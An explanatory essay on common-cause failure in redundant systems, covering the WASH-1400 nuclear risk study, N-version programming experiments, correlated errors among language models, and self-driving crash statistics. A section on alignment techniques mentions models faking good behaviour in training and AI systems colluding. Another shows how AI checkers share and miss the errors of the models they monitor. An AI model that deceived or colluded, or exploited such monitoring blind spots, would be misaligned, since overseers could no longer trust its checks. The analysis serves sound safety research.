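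Adding a third identical pump would hardly help. If the pumps failed independently, it would cut the probability of losing all of them a hundredfold, to 10⁻⁶. In the beta-factor model, the probability only falls from 1.08 × 10⁻³ to 1.00 × 10⁻³, because whatever disables the first two pumps also disables the third. Halving β, perhaps by buying the second pump from another manufacturer, would nearly halve the probability without a third pump. The model is crude for larger groups because it assumes that a shared cause disables every pump, while a real one might disable only two out of four. Its results also depend on an accurate estimate of β.

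### What Rasmussen's team estimated

The team estimated the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors it expected to be operating in the US by about 1980. It put the uncertainty in its probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

The team thought most core melts would kill nobody. To estimate the worse outcomes, it used 140,000 combinations of release size, weather records and census data. It estimated the probability of an accident that killed at least ten people soon afterwards at about 1 in 3 million per reactor-year, and of one that killed at least 1,000 at 1 in 100 million. For 100 reactors, the second probability comes to 1 in a million per year, which the team compared to the chance of a meteorite killing 1,000 people in a US population centre.

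The comparison left out deaths from cancer years after an accident. The team separately estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance would cause 170 such deaths a year, most of them over a few decades.

### The Lewis committee

Critics soon challenged these figures, including the Union of Concerned Scientists in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). After a congressman complained about the study's Executive Summary, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders, to examine the whole report. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group.

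Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called fault trees and event trees sound and wanted the NRC to use them more. They judged WASH-1400 the most complete picture of reactor accident probabilities then available, although they objected to how its team had carried out the calculations. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but were certain that the uncertainty was larger than a factor of five. They also found WASH-1400 so hard to follow that outsiders could not check it properly, and said its Executive Summary described it poorly.

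Their harshest criticism concerned common-cause failure. Rasmussen's team had wanted the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail to enter the core. One rod fails about once in 10,000 times. If the rods fail independently, all three fail with probability 10⁻¹². If instead every rod fails on 1% of the occasions when one does, the probability is 10⁻⁶. The team treated these as a lower and an upper bound and took their geometric mean:

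√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the same two bounds would be about 500 times higher than the team's estimate. The upper bound is what the beta-factor model gives with β at 1%, and it was the only one with any claimed basis in experience. The team reduced it a thousandfold by averaging it with a figure that assumed no shared causes.

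The reviewers preferred a calculation that NRC staff made later from an actual fault. The rapid shutdown system at a reactor in Germany had turned out not to work during a test. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years. If such a fault goes unnoticed for two weeks on average, the system is out of action about 0.006% of the time, which is four to five times the WASH-1400 estimate for a shutdown failure.

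Understating the uncertainty also lowers the expected number of accidents. Rasmussen's team summarised its probabilities by their medians, the values as likely to be too high as too low, but the expected number of accidents depends on the mean. The team assumed lognormal distributions, which have a long tail of high values, so the mean is higher than the median and rises as the uncertainty grows. If the median is 1 in 20,000 and there is a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of five of it, the mean is about 1 in 12,000. If the factor is twenty, the mean is about 1 in 3,800. Someone who accepted the team's median but thought the factor should be twenty rather than five should therefore have expected about three times as many core melts.

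Other evidence suggested that the figures were too high. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff who reviewed the 1974 draft thought the team had generally overestimated accident probabilities, although it had not covered every accident. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the WASH-1400 mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12, and could be too low by a factor of less than 4. It agreed with Lewis that the error range was too narrow. The company had an interest in the outcome because it had helped calculate the trees for the original study.

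### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, seven months before the final report came out, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama who was using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the material around some electrical cables. Cables for supposedly independent safety systems ran close together, in breach of the rules on separating them, so one fire disabled several systems. The operators soon lost seven of the eleven valves that kept the pressure low enough for them to add water. After five and a half hours they lost the other four, and the only pump still adding water was a small one meant for the control rods. Staff repaired the valves in time to keep the core from melting.

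Lewis and colleagues observed that nobody reading WASH-1400 would have picked out fire as an important way for accidents to start. Rasmussen's team did analyse the Browns Ferry fire in an appendix and put the chance that it would have led to a core melt at 1 in 300. Even at those odds, one such fire in about 200 reactor-years implies a core melt every 60,000 reactor-years from fires alone, a third of the rate the team estimated for all causes.

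The 1 in 300 figure was doubtful too. The last four valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank and failed when it ran out, but the team had assumed that they failed at a random moment, which implied a 63% chance of failing earlier than they did. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the same reasoning would give a car that goes 250 miles on a full tank about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next.

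The fire also showed why the estimate could be too high. The operators improvised ways to keep the core covered with water, and the main WASH-1400 calculations made little allowance for such improvisation. Lewis and colleagues thought the study had probably underrated the staff's ability to stop accidents but might also have missed some mistakes with serious consequences, and they saw no way to work out the net effect.

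### Unlisted failures

When assessors leave a failure out of their trees, they in effect give it a probability of zero. Suppose that in the invented plant they left out a cable fire that breaks out once in 1,000 reactor-years and has a 1% chance of causing a core melt. The fire adds 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year to the core-melt frequency, eight times the total for the pipe break. More precise data on the pumps would not have revealed the omission.

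Rasmussen's team admitted that it could not prove its list complete, but thought it was unlikely to have missed anything that would change the overall risk much. Its best argument worked backwards from the harm. A large release requires melted fuel, and the team knew the physical conditions that melt fuel, so every serious accident had to pass through a small number of known stages. This is a good reason to think the list of stages was complete, but a much weaker reason to think the team had found all the causes, because a fire can cut off cooling just as a broken pipe can.

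The team created another gap when it shortened its list of possible paths, which was far too long to analyse, to those that ordinary analysis suggested were likely enough to matter. A path that needs three 1-in-100 failures has a one-in-a-million probability if the failures are independent, so an analyst might reasonably drop it. But a shared cause could make the path much more likely, and nobody would notice if the path had already been dropped. For this reason, Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced by the study's claims to completeness. They recommended protecting plants directly against known shared causes such as fires, earthquakes, floods and sabotage.

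Failures with a shared cause also give operators less warning. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a probability of 1 in 100, then for every accident operators should see about a hundred near misses in which the first two failures happen and the third does not. A fire that disables all three safeguards may occur without any such near misses beforehand.

Even a very small tree can be incomplete. Rychkov, Picoco and Caleca (2024), in *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction*, asked a chatbot to draw a fault tree for a system that needs two of its three components to work. The system fails if A and B fail, if A and C fail, or if B and C fail, but the chatbot left out the last pair. If each component fails 1% of the time, the omission lowers the calculated probability of system failure from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Newer models later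 drew the tree correctly. A power plant has no short description to check the tree against. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, consider large language models a poor fit for the assumption that assessors can identify failures in advance.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the unlisted failures might raise the estimate. Some thought these failures could raise it by a small factor at most, because several hundred reactor-years had produced hardly any warning signs of accidents missing from WASH-1400, with Browns Ferry a possible exception. The physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could list the accidents in so complex a system well enough to be confident that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could show.

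The Union of Concerned Scientists later made similar complaints about risk assessments of nuclear plants. The assessments assumed that the steel vessel around the core could not fail and that ageing did no damage, although ageing materials had killed four workers.

### Three Mile Island and the record since

In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement accepting the Lewis findings (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable.

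Ten weeks later, on 28 March, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A fault in the water supply shut the reactor down, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped.

*Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie* (Hendrie, 1979) had put US commercial experience at about 440 reactor-years that February. At WASH-1400's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt by then was 2.2%. At the upper end of the team's range, 1 in 4,000, the chance was about 10%. If Science Applications was right that the estimate was twelve times too high, the chance was about 0.2%. The accident is therefore strong evidence against the suggestion that WASH-1400 was far too pessimistic, but only moderate evidence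 against WASH-1400 itself.

A core melt by 1979 would have been about nine times as likely at a rate of 1 in 2,000 as at a rate of 1 in 20,000. But stopping the count just after an accident makes the record look as bad as possible. The US has since run roughly 100 reactors for most of five decades without another core melt, bringing its total to about 5,000 reactor-years. The chance of exactly one melt in that many reactor-years is about 19% at a rate of 1 in 20,000 and about 21% at 1 in 2,000, so the full record gives little reason to prefer either estimate, even though they differ by a factor of ten. The plants and their operators have also changed over that time.

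By 2011 power reactors worldwide had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and at least five cores had melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is one per 2,900 reactor-years, about seven times the WASH-1400 rate. The study covered the type of reactor at Fukushima but not the type at Chernobyl. The three Fukushima melts were not independent, since a single tsunami knocked out the power supplies. Counting accidents instead of cores gives three, or one per 4,800 reactor-years or so.

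### Ranking weaknesses when the total is doubtful

Defenders of the method argue that it is mainly useful for finding a plant's weakest points. Rasmussen's team found that a problem with check valves, which let water flow in only one direction, was the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in one of the two reactors it studied. By 1978 the plants with that problem had dealt with it. The team also concluded that small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human error contributed heavily to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC had not changed its priorities to match. All three played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island the following year.

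A ranking of paths can be right even when the total is wrong. If pipes in the invented plant break ten times as often as the analyst thought, every path becomes ten times as frequent, but their order stays the same. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission draws a similar distinction in its own history of the subject, writing that fault trees were good at exposing unexpected weaknesses but gave realistic estimates of core melts only if there was enough data and the engineers were imaginative enough to think of the important accidents.

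But the same errors can affect rankings. If the pumps fail independently, failed recirculation causes four times as many core melts in the invented plant as failed emergency cooling. If a tenth of pump failures are shared, emergency cooling becomes the larger problem, at 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ against 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. An owner who had relied on the first ranking would then have spent money on the wrong system. The ranking would also omit any fire that nobody had listed.

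In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told its staff that they could use WASH-1400 to compare accidents or designs if they took account of the Lewis criticisms, but could not make its probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision. Engineers call the study's method probabilistic risk assessment. It now plays a major role in US reactor regulation, where the NRC combines its results with engineering judgement.

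## Twenty-seven programs that failed together

A plant owner who fears that two pumps share a weakness can buy the second from another manufacturer. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed a similar remedy for software, which they called N-version programming. Several programmers separately write versions of the same program, a computer runs all N versions on each input, and the output is the result that most versions produce. Identical copies would not help, because they would all contain the same mistakes.

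If three versions each fail on 1 input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, at least two of them fail on the same input only about 3 times in a million. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its flaps and slats, and Swedish railways used two to control signals. Yet nobody had rigorously tested whether people who work separately make unrelated mistakes.

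### The experiment

Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Most of the computation is geometry, such as checking whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size.

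Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment, and the tests were different for each program so that no single test could remove the same fault from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Each input produced 241 results, and a single discrepancy counted as a failure. They estimated that the million inputs corresponded to about twenty years of use.

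Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed. The others failed 2, 4, 53, 62, 71, 80, 92, 97, 115, 260, 264, 269, 323, 427, 554, 883, 936, 1,149, 1,368, 2,297 and 9,656 times. The average was about 700 failures in a million inputs, or 0.07%, and the worst program caused half of them. But the failures often fell on the same inputs:

| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
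|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |
| Total | 1,255 |

To test for independence, let P₀ be the probability that no version fails on a given input, and P₁ the probability that exactly one does. Both follow from the separate failure rates if the versions are independent. The probability that two or more fail is then P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over a million inputs this comes to about 127 coincident failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment. With K for the observed number and n for the number of inputs, the test statistic is:

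z = (K − nP) ÷ √(nP(1 − P)) ≈ (1,255 − 127) ÷ √127 ≈ 100

The observed number was therefore about 100 standard deviations above the expected one. Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 to reject independence at the 99% level. If the versions failed independently, we would also expect fewer than one of the million inputs to make three or more of them fail, but 704 did.

Programs from different universities still failed on the same inputs. Version 20, from California, failed on only 0.09% of all inputs, but it failed on all 323 inputs where version 8, from Virginia, failed. The rate at which both failed therefore equaled the failure rate of version 8, the more reliable of the two, which is the upper limit for a conjunction.

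### Why the programs failed together

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more versions. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

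However, programs that share a mistake can still fail on different inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times for this reason, but two or more of them failed on the same input only eight times. In other cases, programs failed on the same input because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs.

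To explain the shared failures, Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing may catch the mistakes only one person makes and leave the ones many people make. They did not blame the specification, which researchers had already corrected during an earlier experiment.

Voting still reduced the failure rate. Across all possible groups of three from the 27 versions, the published counts imply that at least two members fail on an average of 37 inputs in a million, about one-nineteenth of the rate for the average single version. With independent failures, the average would have been about 1 in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have understated the failure rate more than thirtyfold. These figures are averages, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups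 of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles, rejected the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual process and classroom programmers, that 200 tests were too few, and that a stricter method would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

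Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. The 200 tests were only an entry requirement for programs that the students had already tested themselves. They also objected that the critics had never tested for independence and had only counted identical faults, and that counting these does not show how often programs fail together. Two of the 82 faults that the critics found before accepting their programs were identical, compared with two of the 11 they found afterwards. The numbers are small, but they fit the suggestion that testing mostly removes the mistakes that programmers do not share.

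The best evidence came from a later NASA experiment with twenty programs from four universities. Its development method was close to the critics' own, and one of them, John Kelly, took part. The researchers again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Voting among three versions cut the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as a failure. One of the critics, Mark Joseph, argued that a voting system gives a wrong output only if the failing versions agree on the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that cannot produce an answer has also failed. Either view can be right, depending on the use. The Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed, which was safe because the trains stopped. An aircraft in flight may have no equally safe response.

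Knight and Leveson had claimed less than their critics thought. They said that their result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming could still be useful. But they advised against using it in systems that could endanger lives until there was more evidence.

### Hard inputs and easy inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why separate work does not produce independent failures. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. If two programmers work separately, both versions fail on that input with probability θ(x)². To find how often both fail in use, we average over all inputs, weighting each by how often it occurs:

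P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E means the average, and Var(θ) is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. The first term on the right is what an engineer gets by multiplying the two average failure rates. The variance is never negative, so the true figure is at least as high. The two are equal only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose a system works in two kinds of context, one easy and one hard:

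| Context | Share of use | One version fails (θ) | Both fail (θ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Hard | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| All use | 100% | 1.09% | 0.1001% |

Multiplying the averages gives 1.09% × 1.09%, or 0.012%, which is about eight times too low. The hard context produces 92% of all failures, so if one version has failed, the input was probably a hard one, and the other version has nearly a 10% chance of failing on it too. Each further version reduces the chance that all fail by a factor of about ten, whereas it would fall by a factor of 92 if failures were independent.

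In this example, an assessor who multiplies the versions' failure rates within each context and then adds the results, weighted by exposure, gets the correct answer. But the contexts have to be fine enough. If half the inputs in the hard context never cause failures and the other half cause them 20% of the time, the average failure rates stay the same, but the chance that both versions fail doubles to 0.2%.

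Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how this affects voting. They assumed an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000 and no input that would defeat more than 10% of programmers. Under these assumptions, a majority vote needs seventeen versions to bring its failure rate below 10⁻⁹, not the five an engineer would calculate by assuming independence. On any input that defeats more than half of programmers, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely.

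The formula describes the average over all the versions that programmers might write, so a particular pair may do better or worse. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low, because testers would have to wait too long to see enough joint failures. They found the same obstacle to testing single programs.

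### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They considered versions that programmers write by two different methods, A and B, perhaps with different languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A and θ_B, and the formula becomes:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

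The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to do badly on the same inputs, and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two deliberately different versions can fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose two contexts each make up half of all use. Method A fails 0.1% of the time in the first and 10% in the second, and method B does the reverse. Each fails 5.05% of the time on average. Two versions written by method A both fail 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.26% if their failures were independent. With one version from each method, both fail only 0.01% of the time, because one of the two is reliable in each context.

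Littlewood derives a similar result for hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, with harsh operating conditions in place of difficult inputs. However, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance for a real system. Even when covariance is positive, a second method of equal quality should usually improve a system that needs only one version to work. But if the second method produces much less reliable programs, their failures may outweigh the benefit of using a different method.

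### Alignment techniques that fail in the same conditions

AI developers have a similar choice when they combine alignment techniques, which are ways of making AI systems behave as people intend. As we saw, the protection that a combination gives depends on how far its members fail together. To judge this for real techniques, Dung and Mai compared seven of them:

- **Human feedback** trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
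- **AI feedback** uses ratings from another model, guided by written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training** uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.
- **Debate** has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
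- **Iterated amplification** has people split hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined work.

Dung and Mai asked whether each technique might fail under each of seven conditions. Developers may be unwilling to accept the technique's cost. AI abilities may grow very large or jump suddenly. A model may learn early in training to fake good behaviour. Several AI systems may collude. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may make it behave badly in general. Judging an answer may be about as hard as producing one. Finally, a model may behave well in training but apply what it learned dangerously in new situations.

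| Technique | Cost | Rapid progress | Early deception | Collusion | Spreading bad behaviour | Hard to judge | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
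| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

"Yes" means the technique might fail in that condition. The first three techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they share five weaknesses, so using all three adds less protection than you would expect from three techniques. Debate and representation engineering share only one definite weakness. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on adding debate to ordinary training, with representation engineering as a further layer.

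Dung and Mai also think Scientist AI and iterated amplification deserve work because these techniques have few weaknesses. They consider Scientist AI the more practical of the two. Private companies may not pay for either, so they suggest public funding. Another priority is studying how models generalise from alignment training, since six of the seven techniques could fail if models generalise badly.

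Dung and Mai describe the judgements in their table as tentative. They also warn of deception and collusion when discussing iterated amplification, but mark neither as a weakness in the table. Adding them would make the technique look less promising. The table doesn't include the probability of each condition, so it cannot be used to calculate the probability that all the techniques fail. An assessor would also need each technique's failure rate in each condition, and could then average over conditions as Eckhardt and Lee do over inputs. A single shared weakness can account for most of the resulting probability. If there is a 5% chance that models generalise dangerously, and both debate and representation engineering fail when they do, the pair fails at least 5% of the time, however well they complement each other in other conditions.

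### Errors that different language models share

Many safeguards use one AI model to check another, which works only if the checker notices the other model's mistakes. Researchers have now measured how much different models' errors overlap, in one case by repeating the 1986 experiment.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents built on 23 models and had each agent write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of those 48 programs never failed, but two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake of drawing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be different.

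Voting among three of these programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, about a threefold improvement, compared with about nineteenfold for the students' programs. The comparison slightly favors the students, because up to three of the agents' programs came from the same model. But changing the model did not reliably help, and many pairs of programs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting was most useful against unusual mistakes. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed only 419 times.

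*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. About 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than independence would predict, and 72% did on extreme or unusual inputs. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independence would have given, or 24% if all five came from the same model. Asking the models to reason step by step or to be creative made almost no difference.

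Language models often agree on the wrong answer as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Shared errors matter most when models vote or grade other models. A model grading others overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

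Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models and found that those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A majority vote of fifteen independent models, each right just 75% of the time, would have been right on about 98%.

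AI models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters have errors of equal variance and each pair has correlation r, the error variance of their average forecast is (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n times that of a single forecast. For three forecasters, this is 85% at a correlation of 0.77 and 47% at 0.2.

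It is unclear whether better models will fail in more or less similar ways. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in ways less like those of other models. The two studies measured different things, since Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and checked whether the wrong answers matched.

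For a pair of safeguards, the more useful measure is how often both miss the same problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this with fifteen models that judged whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

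If each model accepts 10% of false claims, both accept the same false claim 1% of the time when their errors are independent and 4.2% of the time when the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.36. When errors are rare and equally frequent in both models, the rate at which both err together is close to ρ times the error rate of one model, so the correlation plays much the same role as the beta factor did for pumps.

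Gorbett and colleagues also tested the common advice to choose a checker from a different model family. Doing so lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one way of reading the models' internal activity, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, mostly for reasons other than family. In the 10% example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces them to 2.0%.

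Measuring shared errors normally requires knowing the right answers, which developers often don't have once a system is in use. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoided this need by asking two models about opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. In the models' written answers, this check revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. It missed the cases where both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

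## Self-driving cars and the mix of roads they drive on

The average failure rate of a whole deployment, one of the three system-level claims, weights each context by its share of use, much as Eckhardt and Lee weighted inputs. If context i has exposure weight wᵢ and failure rate rᵢ, the overall rate R is:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, made these weights a standard part of software reliability. In a 1993 article he described a system's operational profile, a list of the operations it performs with the probability of each. If testers draw their tests in the same proportions, the failure rate they see estimates the rate users will see. The estimate goes out of date when users start to use the system differently.

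Suppose a self-driving car crashes once per million miles on highways and five times per million miles in cities. If it drives 70% of its miles on highways, its overall rate is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5, or 2.2 crashes per million miles. If the company splits the car's miles evenly between highways and cities, the rate rises to 3.0, although the car has not changed. The company could also make a worse car look better. If both crash rates rose by a fifth but the car drove 90% of its miles on highways, the overall rate would fall from 2.2 to about 1.7.

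### Better on every road and worse overall

When two drivers cover different mixes of roads, the overall rates can even rank them in the wrong order. In this invented example, the self-driving car has a lower crash rate than human drivers on both kinds of road:

| | Highway crashes per million miles | City crashes per million miles | Share of miles in cities | Overall crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
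| Human drivers | 1.2 | 6 | 30% | 2.64 |
| Self-driving car | 1 | 5 | 90% | 4.60 |

The self-driving car's crash rate is a sixth lower than the human driver's on each road but 74% higher overall, because the car does most of its driving on roads where both crash more. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It cannot happen if both drivers split their driving among the roads in the same proportions, because the overall difference in their crash rates is then a weighted sum of the differences on each road, all of which favour the car.

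Something close to this happened with Tesla's Autopilot, which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. From 2018, Tesla published quarterly crash rates for cars using Autopilot and cars using only active safety features such as emergency braking. Autopilot's rate was 43% lower on average. But Goodall (2023) pointed out in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* that drivers used Autopilot mostly on freeways. About 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, compared with 30% of the other miles.

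Goodall recalculated both rates as if all the cars had driven 28% of their miles on freeways, the share in a large study of ordinary drivers. Those drivers crashed about twice as often per mile on other roads as on freeways. The correction raised Autopilot's rate by about 60% and the other rate by about 1%, and Autopilot's average advantage shrank from 43% to 10%. In two of the eleven quarters, Autopilot's rate became the higher one. In the second quarter of 2019, for example, it rose from 30.6 to 49.4 crashes per 100 million miles, while the other rate rose from 45.7 to 46.3.

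The 10% is a rough figure because the road shares came from a study of 28 cars, mostly around Boston, and Goodall had to assume that the crash rate with Autopilot on, like the rate for ordinary drivers, is twice as high off the freeway as on it.

### RAND's 275 million miles

Before companies had much of a record to adjust, researchers asked how long a record they would need. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, used the reasoning behind the 3 ÷ n rule. Human drivers in the US were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article on the study. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, the developer needs this many miles without a death:

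ln(20) ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take 12.5 years. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before selling the cars.

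Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since driven that far, though with paying passengers. It had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and was adding more than 4 million a week, by its own account in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At that rate, it must have passed 275 million miles in early July.

That does not settle the question of deaths. RAND's figure applies only if nobody dies in any of those miles, and a single death raises it to about 435 million. The figure also uses a national average over all roads. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that human drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes on surface streets (all roads except freeways) 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston. The miles needed are inversely proportional to the human rate, so a car would need 8.4 times as many miles without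 a fatal crash in Boston as in Memphis to show that it is as safe as local drivers. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough in the cities where it operates for a statistical test of fatal crashes.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo does have enough miles to test more common outcomes. Its main comparison covers crashes on surface streets in which anyone was injured, in any vehicle or on foot, whoever was at fault:

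| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The two overall rates are weighted averages of the city rates, with each city's share of Waymo's miles as its weight. Waymo calculates that average human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but about 59% of those 841 crashes, because the benchmark crash rate for human drivers there is so high. The overall reduction is 82%, but it would be 73% without San Francisco. It therefore depends on Waymo's present mix of cities, and would change if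 the company grew mainly in places like Los Angeles.

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, a reduction of 55. This implies three such crashes where the benchmark predicts about 58. With so few crashes, the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8. If the benchmark is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is 85% to 99%.

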